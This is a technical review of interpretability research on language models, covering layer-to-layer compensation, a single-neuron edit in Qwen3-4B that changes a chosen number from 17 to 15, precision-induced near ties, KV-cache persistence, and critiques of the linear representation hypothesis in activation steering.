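Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a sign of compensation in runs that nobody had interfered with, which suggests it is not purely an artefact of intervention. In the first two-thirds of models from five of seven families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Doubling a layer's addition made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the addition made the next layer push in the direction of what was missing, mostly in early layers. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern can't be the only source of self-repair.

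Ahmad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about individual neurons. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They gradually varied the strength of this signal and measured how much 81 later units, including neurons, contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a roughly straight line, and 52 of those lines sloped against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units already oppose the signal in ordinary runs, and that ablation removes this opposition along with the signal, so no backup has to switch on.

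The lines also predicted reasonably well the results at doses left out of the fit, which makes a sudden switch unlikely within the normal range of activations. But the evidence covers only one kind of question, answered with a single token. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The two figures measure different things, and swapping in a partner's value does not necessarily shorten the final vector, as removing a head often does.

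Compensation may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models on the name task. They then repeated the test while holding selected later heads at their original outputs so they could not compensate.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the margin | Fall with selected later heads held fixed |
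|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The margin rose slightly in the three smallest models, even though they had lost heads that favoured the right name. In the largest model, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output. Later heads still compensate in large models, since holding them fixed made the damage worse at every size (last column). Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may be changing in the opposite direction and cancelling part of the benefit, but have not tested this.

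Part of the difference fits the counterweight account. Certain heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to write. In ordinary runs, they reduced the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so less opposition could fall away in the largest model. The Pythia models date from 2023 and have at most 12 billion parameters, so these results can't establish whether the trend continues in today's far larger models.

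Compensation can also hide damage to components that are still in place. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. With better settings, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, so testing the smallest model would have been a poor way to predict how the same compression affects the largest.

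## A neuron that changes a model's choice from 17 to 15

Later layers can amplify a change as well as compensate for it. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced an example through Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. They asked the model for an integer between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. Then they raised the activation of one neuron from −9.86 to −8.04, only at the token before the answer, and the model answered 15. Qwen3-4B writes numbers one digit at a time, and its first digit was 1 both times. The edit was therefore over by the time the model processed the 1 and computed the second digit.

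All thirty numbers are correct answers, so an edit can change the model's choice without making the answer wrong. In most other tasks, one answer is better or more familiar than the rest, which makes a preference hard to isolate.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of every number directly instead of counting sampled replies. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.98. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the model's probabilities were much more even. The most likely number was 15, at 0.07, when an even spread would give each number 0.03. Instruction tuning narrowed the choice in all fifteen pairs of models that Ansari compared, but 17 was the most likely number for only seven of the tuned models.

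### Finding the neuron

The neuron is number 8172 in layer 29, or L29:8172, counting from zero. To find it, Huang and Liu compared activations on requests for a number from 1 to 30 with activations on similar requests for other ranges. They then ranked neurons by how much these differences should affect the answer. L29:8172 came 31st when they used each neuron's direct effect on the first digit, but first when they used gradients, which take the later layers into account.

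Huang and Liu then set the leading candidates to zero. With a range of 1 to 40, zeroing L29:8172 raised the share of sampled replies equal to 17 from 2% to 77% on wordings not used in the search. They also zeroed 100 random neurons with output vectors of similar length, and zeroing these never raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

The edit that produced 15 was much smaller, adding about 1.82 to the activation. That is a quarter of the typical difference in this neuron's activation between requests for 1 to 30 and requests for 1 to 35. The activation stayed negative, so the neuron still subtracted its output vector from the residual stream, but less of it.

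Moving the neuron towards zero favoured 17 over 15 when the range was 1 to 40, but 15 over 17 when it was 1 to 30. Huang and Liu compared the two ranges in twelve wordings, setting the neuron to zero each time. The margin of 17 over 15 fell in all twelve at 1 to 30, by a median of 1.47 nats, and rose in all twelve at 1 to 40, by a median of 1.46. The range may not be the only cause, because the neuron's starting value and the text before the answer also changed with it.

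### The same edit in eighteen prompts

Huang and Liu tested edits of +1.82 and −1.82 on eighteen wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 30, twelve of which they had also used to choose the neuron. They predicted beforehand that adding 1.82 would favour 17 over 23 and that subtracting it would do the opposite. Of the 36 results, 34 matched the prediction and the other two were too small to count. The direction of an effect can therefore be quite predictable, at least across similar prompts and for someone who has already tested the neuron.

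The margin of 17 over 15 fell in all eighteen prompts, by an average of 0.284 nats. Adding a vector of the same length from a different neuron in the same layer raised the margin in all eighteen, by an average of 0.074 nats, so not every disturbance of that size lowers the margin.

But the answer changed from 17 to 15 in only one prompt, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." In that prompt, 17 started 0.39 nats ahead of 15, which made it about one and a half times as likely. The median gap across the eighteen prompts was about 20 nats, a ratio of nearly 400 million to one. The next smallest gap was 3.03 nats, or about 20 to one.

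The table compares this prompt with two wordings that Huang and Liu tested later. Each margin is the lead of 7 over 5 as the second digit, after the model has written 1. The edit for the second prompt was 5% larger.

| Prompt | Margin before | Change | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." | 0.390 | −0.420 | −0.030 | 17, then 15 |
| "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." | 10.931 | −0.360 | 10.571 | 17 both times |
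| "Make one numerical choice: an integer between 1 and 30, including the endpoints." | 5.853 | −0.416 | 5.437 | 17 both times |

The edit moved the margin by a similar amount each time. Even if you knew the exact size of that shift, you would need the starting margin to predict the answer, and the neuron's activation does not tell you that margin. In the first prompt, the margin fell smoothly as Huang and Liu increased the edit in small steps, and the answer switched somewhere between 87.5% and 100% of the full edit.

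The edit also had opposite effects on 17 depending on which rival one compares it with. These are the probabilities in the prompt where the answer changed:

| Number | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.5961 | 0.4924 |
| 15 | 0.4037 | 0.5074 |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 |

The probability of 17 fell by about 17%, but that of 23 fell by about 45%, so the margin of 17 over 23 rose by 0.40 nats, as Huang and Liu had predicted. Someone who had studied only 17 and 23 might have concluded that L29:8172 favours 17 when its activation rises, and would then have been surprised when the model answered 15.

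### Near ties

Near ties make outputs hard to predict even when nobody edits a neuron. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. They always took the most probable token (greedy decoding), which people often assume gives the same text every time. Across six models, 49 to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

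As in the earlier example with two tokens, the top token changes only when the disturbance is larger than its starting lead over the runner-up. Du and colleagues found that rounding errors built up through the layers by similar amounts whether or not the token changed, but the margins differed. On maths problems in the small model TinyLlama, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged and 5.9 where they agreed. Digits were over-represented eightfold among the tokens that changed.

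Other people's prompts can also change the model's choice, because servers usually process several prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes training models to keep a wider margin between the leading tokens. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35%, but the remaining changes still occurred at a median gap of 0.125. Ansari ran the number task on two machines with different hardware and number formats, and greedy decoding picked the same number in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, the two machines resolved a near tie differently.

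After Huang and Liu's edit, 15 led 17 by only 0.030 nats. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, points out that BF16 logits are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. A lead of 0.030 is smaller than the smallest of these steps, so in BF16 it would round to either a tie or a larger lead. Huang and Liu used 32-bit numbers, which avoid this problem. In a 16-bit format, the model might well have answered 17 after the same edit.

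### Measuring the change with KL divergence

To measure how far an edit moves the probabilities of all thirty numbers at once, Huang and Liu use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution p and an original distribution q, it is

KL(p‖q) = sum over n of p(n) × log(p(n) / q(n)).

The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms it is in nats. In the prompt where the answer changed, nearly all of the probability is on 17 and 15, so two terms are enough:

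0.4924 × log(0.4924 / 0.5961) + 0.5074 × log(0.5074 / 0.4037) = −0.094 + 0.116 = 0.022.

The edit changed the model's top answer from 17 to 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.022 nats. In another of the eighteen prompts, the divergence was almost the same, at 0.021 nats, but the top answer remained 23. The answer changed in the first case because the top answer was nearly tied with one that the edit favoured.

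Felicio explains why KL divergence is a poor guide to whether the model's top choice changed. For small disturbances, the margin shifts in proportion to the disturbance, while KL divergence grows roughly with its square. A very small KL divergence can therefore accompany a shift large enough to reverse a near tie.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is a more useful measure for this purpose. For Huang and Liu's switch, it is about 0.10. Felicio compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them. The share of tokens for which the model's top choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Average total variation therefore helps estimate how many tokens will change over a long text, but it does not identify which ones.

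### An estimate that missed the switch

Huang and Liu also checked how well they could estimate the edit's effect on one prompt from its effects on the other seventeen. For each of the thirty numbers, they took the median change in log-probability across those seventeen prompts. They added these changes to the remaining prompt's starting log-probabilities and rescaled the result so the probabilities summed to 1.

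They measured the error as the KL divergence between the real distribution after the edit and the estimated one. The estimates had 89% less total error across the eighteen prompts than a baseline that assumed the edit had no effect, and 96% less in the median prompt. In the prompt where the model's choice switched, the error fell from 0.0219 to 0.0024 nats, also by 89%.

However, the estimate for that prompt still put 17 ahead by 0.11 nats. The model initially favored 17 by 0.39 nats, and the typical fall in that margin was about 0.28 nats, too small to change the choice. The actual fall was 0.42 nats, which put 15 ahead by 0.03, so the estimate was close but predicted the wrong choice.

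In the other seventeen prompts, the estimate gave the right favourite, but so would assuming that the edit had no effect, because the favourite did not change. The estimate was therefore no better than that assumption at predicting the favourite, even though it captured most of the change in the probabilities.

Huang and Liu made the estimates behind the 89% after they had all the results. The eighteen prompts are close variants of one another, and two of them account for 86% of the total movement. The method also uses the prompt's full starting distribution and measured effects from seventeen similar prompts, which is far more information than one activation provides.

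They compared it with simpler estimates that change only the probability of each first digit. Such an estimate does not change the relative probabilities of 15 and 17, since both begin with 1. Even if it used the exact new first-digit probabilities, a simpler estimate could have removed only 41% of the error.

### From the edited token to the second digit

The edit can affect the second digit because a transformer stores some of its results from earlier tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes this store, the key-value cache. At each layer, the model keeps a key vector and a value vector for every token it has processed. When an attention head processes a new token, it compares that token's query vector with the stored keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier token. It then adds up the stored values using those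 weights. If someone alters a stored key or value, the model uses the altered version when it processes later tokens.

L29:8172 is in layer 29's MLP, which runs after that layer's attention block. The edit could therefore change only the keys and values that layers 30 to 35 stored for the token before the answer. Huang and Liu confirmed that everything stored in earlier layers or for earlier tokens stayed the same.

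They then swapped stored keys and values between the edited and unedited runs before the model processed the 1. Swapping all the changed keys and values gave each run the other's second digit, with exactly the other's probabilities. This follows from the design, since nothing else differed between the runs. Partial swaps were more informative. Of the three pairs of layers they tested, swapping layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect, producing about 68% of the difference in the margin. Swapping only the values in these layers produced about 54%, and swapping only the keys about 14%.

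Inserting the edited keys and values from layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered the margin of 7 over 5 from 0.390 to 0.104, but the margin was still positive, so the answer stayed at 17. Inserting the unedited keys and values into the edited run raised the margin from −0.030 to 0.257, which changed the answer from 15 back to 17. The two swaps moved the margin by almost the same amount, but only the second changed the answer, because the edited run started much closer to a tie.

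Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found similar persistence in a different model family. They asked Google's Gemma4-12B-it for sums and differences up to 99, and identified 22 directions in the residual stream that control its answer. Nine mostly set the digit the model is about to write. The other thirteen have no direct effect on that digit, but they carry the full number.

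Suppose the nine directions come from a run with the answer 52 and the thirteen from a run with the answer 57. The model still writes 5 first, and then usually writes 7. Across pairs of numbers that share a first digit, the swap redirected the second digit in 77.6% of cases. The probability of the first digit hardly changed, so someone who checked only the next token would have missed the effect. Juan and colleagues traced the effect through the stored keys and values and found it again in Ministral-3-14B.

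Their edits changed the second digit much more reliably than Huang and Liu's, probably because they replaced a large part of the number's internal representation instead of nudging one neuron.

Altered keys and values do not always have much effect on later tokens, though. *VERS* (2026) edits a reasoning model's internal state at paragraph breaks to reduce expressions of doubt. In a test on 1.93 million tokens, the edits strongly changed the probability of the token right after each break. They could affect the other tokens only through the stored keys and values, and those tokens' probabilities changed very little. The second digit of a number depends heavily on what the model computed one token earlier, but most words in a long answer probably depend much less on any single paragraph break.

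### Two attention changes with the same immediate effect

Huang and Liu next traced the edit's effect into the attention heads that use the stored values while the model processes the 1. They put the unedited values for layers 32 and 33 into the edited run and recorded what each head in layer 33 then added to the residual stream. They inserted these recorded outputs into the original edited run, replacing only head 26's output in one test and the outputs of the other 31 heads in another.

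The two replacements changed the residual stream by vectors of almost equal length, 1.74 and 1.73. Their immediate effects on the margin of 7 over 5 were also nearly equal, at 0.0224 nats for head 26 and 0.0232 for the other heads. By the end of the model, head 26's effect had grown to 0.153 and the other heads' effect to 0.034. Both effects were large enough to restore 17, because the edited run's margin was only −0.030.

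Head 26's final effect was about 4.5 times as large as that of the 31 heads, even though a forecast based on immediate effects would have ranked the 31 heads slightly higher.

Two more layers follow layer 33. To test whether their MLPs caused the difference, Huang and Liu held the MLP outputs fixed at their values from the edited run before either replacement. The table gives the effect of each replacement on the margin, in nats. Huang and Liu calculated the two middle rows from saved internal values instead of rerunning the model.

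| MLP outputs held fixed | Effect of head 26 | Effect of the other 31 heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| Layer 34 | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Layer 35 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| Layers 34 and 35 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0025 |

With both MLPs held fixed, the gap almost disappeared. The later MLPs had strongly amplified head 26's contribution, the opposite of self-repair. The final normalisation, through which entropy neurons change a model's confidence, accounted for only about 0.00003 nats of the gap.

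When layer 34's MLP could respond, it increased head 26's effect from 0.088 to 0.153 and reduced that of the other heads from 0.062 to 0.034. But it does not always strengthen head 26's effect and weaken that of the rest, because the direction of its response can depend on layer 35's MLP. In the prompt "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive," its response increased the effect of the other 31 heads by 0.011 when layer 35's MLP was also free to respond, and reduced it by 0.012 when layer 35's MLP was fixed. With both MLPs fixed in the same prompt, head 26's effect was slightly smaller than that of the other heads, although it had been larger before.

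Replacing head 26 produced 82% of the effect of replacing all of layer 33's heads, but it reversed only 36% of the change that the original edit had caused. The rest of that change came through other heads and layers.

### The same neuron in other number ranges

Huang and Liu had already found that later layers process this neuron's output differently depending on the request. For each of seven number ranges, they slightly raised and lowered the selected neuron's activation in Qwen3-4B and two related models, and recorded how the probabilities of the nine possible first digits changed. They compared these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of change have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated.

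The direct responses, which leave out the later layers' reactions, were almost identical across ranges, with average similarities of 0.996, 0.993 and 0.998 in the three models. The full responses were much less similar, with averages of 0.66, 0.53 and 0.78. Anyone who predicted the neuron's effect from its output vector would have expected nearly the same result for every range.

In Qwen3-4B, the later layers cancelled most of the neuron's direct effect in the range 21 to 40. The direct response was about 0.07 in size, and the full response was about 0.02. In three comparisons between ranges, holding the later MLP outputs fixed removed on average 60 to 85% of the difference in responses, depending on the model.

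A neuron's direct contribution to the output can also be a small part of its total effect. In two wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40, setting L29:8172 to zero changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 23 to 17. Measured before the final normalisation, the loss of the neuron's direct contribution made up about 7% of the shift from 2 towards 1 as the first digit. Changes in the outputs of the MLPs in layers 32 to 35 made up about 87%.

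Huang and Liu also tested how much the neuron contributes when its activation changes naturally. They compared runs in which the model had seen different numbers earlier in the conversation. In Qwen3-4B, the neuron's activation differed by 4.9 between runs, well over twice the size of the edit that turned 17 into 15. But copying the activation from one run into a second moved the second run's answer probabilities less than 0.1% of the way towards the first's, as measured using a relative of KL divergence.

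Part of a prompt's influence passes through layer 29, but not mainly through this neuron. For ordinary requests and requests for a random number, copying the whole residual stream after that layer moved the probabilities 42% of the way by the same measure, while copying only the neuron's activation moved them slightly in the wrong direction. So although L29:8172 is a useful place to intervene, its activation carries little of the information that normally makes the answers differ.

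### How far the result extends

Huang and Liu chose the main prompt because its answer changed. It was the only change in the model's preferred answer among the 199 conditions they had measured, which included edits to a second neuron and several controls. The experiment therefore shows how a switch can happen, but not how often.

The evidence is also limited to one model family. Huang and Liu traced the route through the stored keys and values, attention heads and later MLPs only in Qwen3-4B, and ran supporting tests in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. They searched Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and found no single neuron in either that met their criterion.

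To test whether the later MLPs behaved the same way with other wordings, Huang and Liu wrote twelve new ones and fixed the neuron, the size of the edit and the attention head in advance. A wording qualified for the follow-up only if the unedited model answered 17, and only one qualified. The model answered 15 to five of the others and a different number to three, and it had not settled on a number within 80 tokens for the remaining three. Huang and Liu did not apply the edit to these eleven wordings, so the results are not evidence for or against the proposed route.

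In the wording that qualified, head 26 again had a larger effect than the other 31 heads. Holding the later MLP outputs fixed reduced the gap from 0.147 to 0.010 nats. The model answered 17 throughout, because the edit had left that answer 5.4 nats ahead of 15.

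## One direction that produces four behaviours at four strengths

When Huang and Liu raised a neuron's activation by 1.82, they added 1.82 times its output vector to the residual stream. A researcher can do the same with any vector, whether or not a neuron writes it:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Training fixes a neuron's direction, and its activation supplies the strength. In steering, the researcher chooses both.

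John Hewitt of Columbia University trained a single vector v that steers a language model for four different tasks at four different strengths α (*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Even someone who knew the direction exactly would need to know the strength to predict the behaviour. The result contradicts a common assumption in steering, that v stands for a concept and a larger α means more of it.

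### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a well-trained language model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Hewitt tests two more specific claims from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

- **Composition as addition:** a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. For feedback in an informal style, it adds a vector for feedback and a vector for informal writing.
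- **Intensity as scaling:** the length of a concept's vector reflects how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is. If a text probably refers to Monday but leaves some doubt, the model adds a shorter Monday vector.

Olah's note allows for exceptions to the second claim. A feature that records a memorised example might be present or absent, with nothing in between.

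If both claims held, and the later layers also responded in proportion to what they received, steering would be easy to forecast. Writing f(v) for the change that v makes to some behaviour, we would have

f(αv) = αf(v) and f(v + w) = f(v) + f(w).

One test of each vector at one strength would then be enough to predict every other strength and every combination.

The condition about later layers is easy to overlook. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into the claim that a model embeds features linearly in its activations and the claim that a linear calculation can recover them. The first can hold without the second. Suppose a model has a million features, of which at most 100 are present at once. By a classical result, a constant times 100 × log(1,000,000 / 100), or about 920, neurons are enough to recover them if nonlinear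 decoding is allowed. But being able to recover a feature doesn't tell you what the later layers will do when someone doubles it.

Hewitt accepts that language models contain a surprising amount of linear structure. Adding vectors often steers them well, and linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, recover many concepts. But he objects to treating linearity as something researchers can rely on.

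### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt found the vector using gradient descent, which adjusts its coordinates in small steps to improve a score, rather than by taking the difference between two averages. The score increased when the vector made example responses more probable. It also included a penalty based on KL divergence, which in this kind of training usually keeps the steered model's probabilities close to the original model's.

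One of the four tasks was to make the model write responses that a judge model would class as having negative sentiment. An example prompt is a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work, but switched because ordinary responses already tend to be slightly positive.

He found a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding α₁v steered for the first task alone, adding α₂v steered for the second alone, and so on. This could not happen if the effects were proportional to the strength, because their ratio would then be the same at every strength. For example, if a vector raised the score for one task by 1 and for another by 0.1, then at four times the strength it would raise them by 4 and 0.4.

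However, a change in which output is most probable is weaker evidence than a change in the direction's effect, because it can happen even when every logit changes linearly. Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 2 + α and −1 + 2.5α. The first token is the most probable at α = 0, the second at α = 1.5 and the third at α = 3. The second token loses first place while its own logit is still rising. Such competition could contribute to a switch between mutually exclusive behaviours. It is a less likely explanation where one response could satisfy several tasks at once, since a negative response can have many other qualities too.

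### How the effect can change with strength

In a separate note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt explains why later layers need not respond in proportion. Although the final stream is a sum, adding v partway through changes the input to every later block, so the result is not just the original stream plus v. Most of the difference comes from normalisation and the nonlinear functions in the MLPs, and attention adds to it by drawing on other tokens.

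The note also points out that a network without residual connections can be written as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on all the others, but this doesn't imply that the network responds linearly to steering. Hewitt thinks residual connections probably make it easier for a model to learn functions that additive changes can steer. That would be a tendency of training, though, and researchers have to check it case by case.

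Two ReLU units are enough to make the effect of one direction change with its strength. Suppose both read the stream along v. The first has the value ReLU(α − 1), so it turns on when the strength α passes 1, and it adds its value to the score for behaviour A. The second has the value ReLU(α − 3). It adds its value to the score for behaviour B and subtracts twice its value from the score for A.

| Strength | First unit | Second unit | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
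|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At strength 3, the vector produces only A, and at strength 5 it produces only B. Someone who tested strengths from 1 to 3 would see A's score rise in a straight line and predict a score of 4 at strength 5, but the actual score there is 0.

Four behaviours don't require many more units. Nine units with thresholds at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 can produce four peaks, at strengths 1, 3, 5 and 7. A single MLP layer in a large model has thousands of neurons.

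The prompt also affects which behaviour appears. If it already contributes 2 along v, adding v at strength 3 has the same effect as strength 5 did in the table, so the model produces B instead of A. For the same four strengths to work on many prompts, the prompts' contributions along v must be small compared with the gaps between the strengths.

Normalisation also bends the response, because each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream. Suppose the original stream has a length of 10 and v has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to it. After rescaling to length 1, the part along v is

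α / √(100 + α²).

The component along v is 0.45 at strength 5, 0.71 at strength 10, 0.89 at strength 20 and 0.97 at strength 40. Doubling the strength from 20 to 40 adds little to this component, but it reduces the part that came from the prompt from 0.45 to 0.24, so the later layers receive much less of the original context.

In a small exploratory test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, raising a single neuron's activation had opposite effects at different strengths. The prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the test measured how far "Austin" led the generic continuation "the". Raising the activation by 0.25 to 2 increased the lead by around 0.1 to 0.15 logits, while much larger increases or decreases reduced it sharply. The evidence is thin because the test used only one prompt and the initial gain was so small, but the direction was one that the model itself writes.

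### Two vectors and an unrelated sum

Hewitt's second experiment tests whether adding two vectors combines their effects. He trained two vectors, each of which steered the model well on a different task. When he added them, the sum steered the model toward an unrelated third task. If the vectors had combined as the hypothesis suggests, the model's responses would have met both of the original tasks at once.

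Again, one later unit can produce this pattern. Let p be the amount of the first vector in the stream and q the amount of the second, and let

u = ReLU(p + q − 1.5).

Suppose the scores for the three tasks are p − 2u, q − 2u and 2u. With only the first vector, p is 1 and q is 0, so u is 0 and the scores are 1, 0 and 0. With only the second, the scores are 0, 1 and 0. With both, p and q are 1 and u is 0.5, so the scores are 0, 0 and 1.

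Testing the two vectors separately would not reveal their combined effect, because u is zero in both tests. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of vectors grows. Twenty vectors have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, even if each vector is tested at only one strength.

Combining vectors can also fail when nobody has trained them to combine badly. Hewitt cites Hong and colleagues (2026) and van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who both had difficulty steering reliably for several concepts at once, though they also proposed ways to improve the results. These failures are less dramatic than a switch to an unrelated task, and they could have other causes, such as poor individual vectors.

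### Are the vectors too unnatural to count?

The main objection to both experiments is that Hewitt searched for vectors that would behave this way. A steering vector for a large model has thousands of coordinates, so gradient descent may have found a combination that no ordinary text would produce. Ablation raises a similar worry. On this view, the experiments show what a network can be made to do but provide little evidence about how it normally represents concepts.

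The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts have directions, not that every direction stands for a concept. A defender could therefore accept both of Hewitt's results and reply that his vectors never represented anything.

Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to think the usual vectors are more natural. An average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and it isn't clear what should count as a basic feature. He adds that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, harm the quality of the text less and cause fewer unwanted effects. He cites, among other work, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, in which Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train vectors with an objective based on preferred responses. They developed it because steering a model's internal states had often worked less well than asking in the prompt.

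Hewitt mentions a 2026 essay by Africa that offers some intuitions for why difference vectors should work, partly on grounds of naturalness. Hewitt sees some merit in these intuitions but doesn't think the vectors perform especially well. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* supports his view of their performance. With one widely used method based on differences, many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength, and the effect on the others varied greatly between inputs.

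Better steering doesn't show that a vector is natural, though. A vector could work well because it triggers a response that ordinary text never triggers. Hewitt's other reply is more persuasive. He challenges critics to give a formal definition of naturalness that they can defend and that excludes his examples, and he allows that one may exist. One candidate would be based on how far the residual stream extends along v in ordinary text. If it never came near α₄v, we would learn little about normal use from the behaviour at that strength.

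Even without a definition, the first experiment undermines the common practice of steering with a vector and naming it after the behaviour that appears. By that test, Hewitt's vector stands for negative sentiment at one strength and for something else at each of the other three. To argue that it doesn't really represent negative sentiment, a researcher needs evidence beyond successful steering, and would need the same evidence for vectors found in other ways.

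### Activations in ordinary use

Some models learn representations that break the simple rules without an optimised vector. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the sum of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday points in exactly the same direction as the vector for Tuesday. Hewitt considers this a mild exception, because a linear calculation can still recover the day. He also cites recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences. These networks learned a nonlinear, onion-like representation of position, which is a stronger exception, but they are quite unlike current language models.

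Other results suggest that a direction's effect is often close to proportional to its strength over a limited range, as with the true-or-false signal that Ahmad and colleagues varied. Shone and Dunlap also found stable meanings across layers, which would be surprising if directions routinely changed their meaning. Neither study looked for a direction that switches between several behaviours, so they can't rule one out.

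In his conclusion, Hewitt cites the distinction in Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* between a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, and a weak one, that some are. Hewitt's experiments are compatible with the weak hypothesis. But he argues that a direction behaving linearly in some contexts does not justify relying on linearity to control or monitor a model.

How much this matters when reading a recorded activation depends on how often the residual stream crosses the relevant thresholds on ordinary text. Hewitt's experiments don't measure how often this happens, because he added the vectors artificially. To find out for a particular direction, a researcher would have to record the range of values it takes on ordinary text, then test its effect at several points in that range on more than one kind of prompt.

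## Forecasting the side effects of steering before it is applied

Hewitt searched for steering vectors with unwanted side effects. Most people who steer a model want a vector that changes only one thing, such as one that makes a chatbot more concise without making it less careful. They usually discover its other effects only after applying it.

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues amplified SAE features and found that this changed the model's behaviour in ways the texts activating those features had not suggested. In the same year, Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varies between inputs and sometimes runs opposite to the intended direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite both results as evidence that a clear description of a feature is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. They and others have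 since tried to measure how much of a vector's effect can be predicted before it is applied.

### A straight-line forecast

The most direct method treats the rest of the model as if it responded in a straight line to a small push. If h is the residual stream, v the steering vector and α its strength, then

change in the logits ≈ α × J(h)v,

where J(h) is the Jacobian of the logits, their table of rates of change at the current state. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a matching formula for the activation of any later feature k:

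change in feature k ≈ α × (g(h) · v),

where g(h) lists how fast feature k's activation rises along each coordinate of the stream. If v overlaps with the lists of many later features, steering with v will disturb all of them.

This is called a first-order approximation. Computing it requires a normal run of the prompt and the same automatic differentiation that developers use to train networks, but no steering. It can be much better than looking at direct effects, as Huang and Liu found when searching for their neuron. It also needs far more information than one activation, because J(h) depends on the whole internal state.

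The earlier example with two neurons shows how the forecast can fail. Let s be the amount that someone adds to the logit of Y, and let the second neuron respond as before:

logit of Y = 0.8 + s − 2 × ReLU(c + s − 1.0).

The table compares the straight-line forecast for s = 0.5 with the real change in three contexts.

| c | Rate of change before the push | Forecast | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
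| 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The rate of change is +1 when c is 0 and −1 when c is 1.2, so a rate measured in one context can have the wrong sign in another. When c is 0.8, even the correct rate gives the wrong forecast. The second neuron is off before the push, so it doesn't affect the rate, but the push turns it on. With a push of 0.1, it would have stayed off and the forecast would have been exact.

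Real models mostly use smooth functions such as Swish, so the forecast's error grows gradually as the push gets stronger. For small pushes, the error grows roughly with the square of the strength α, so doubling α roughly quadruples it. Hewitt's vector is an extreme case because it produces four behaviours at four strengths, and no single rate of change could forecast them all. The forecast also covers only one token at a time. Once steering changes a word in the output, the model's later states change too, and forecasting from them requires a new Jacobian.

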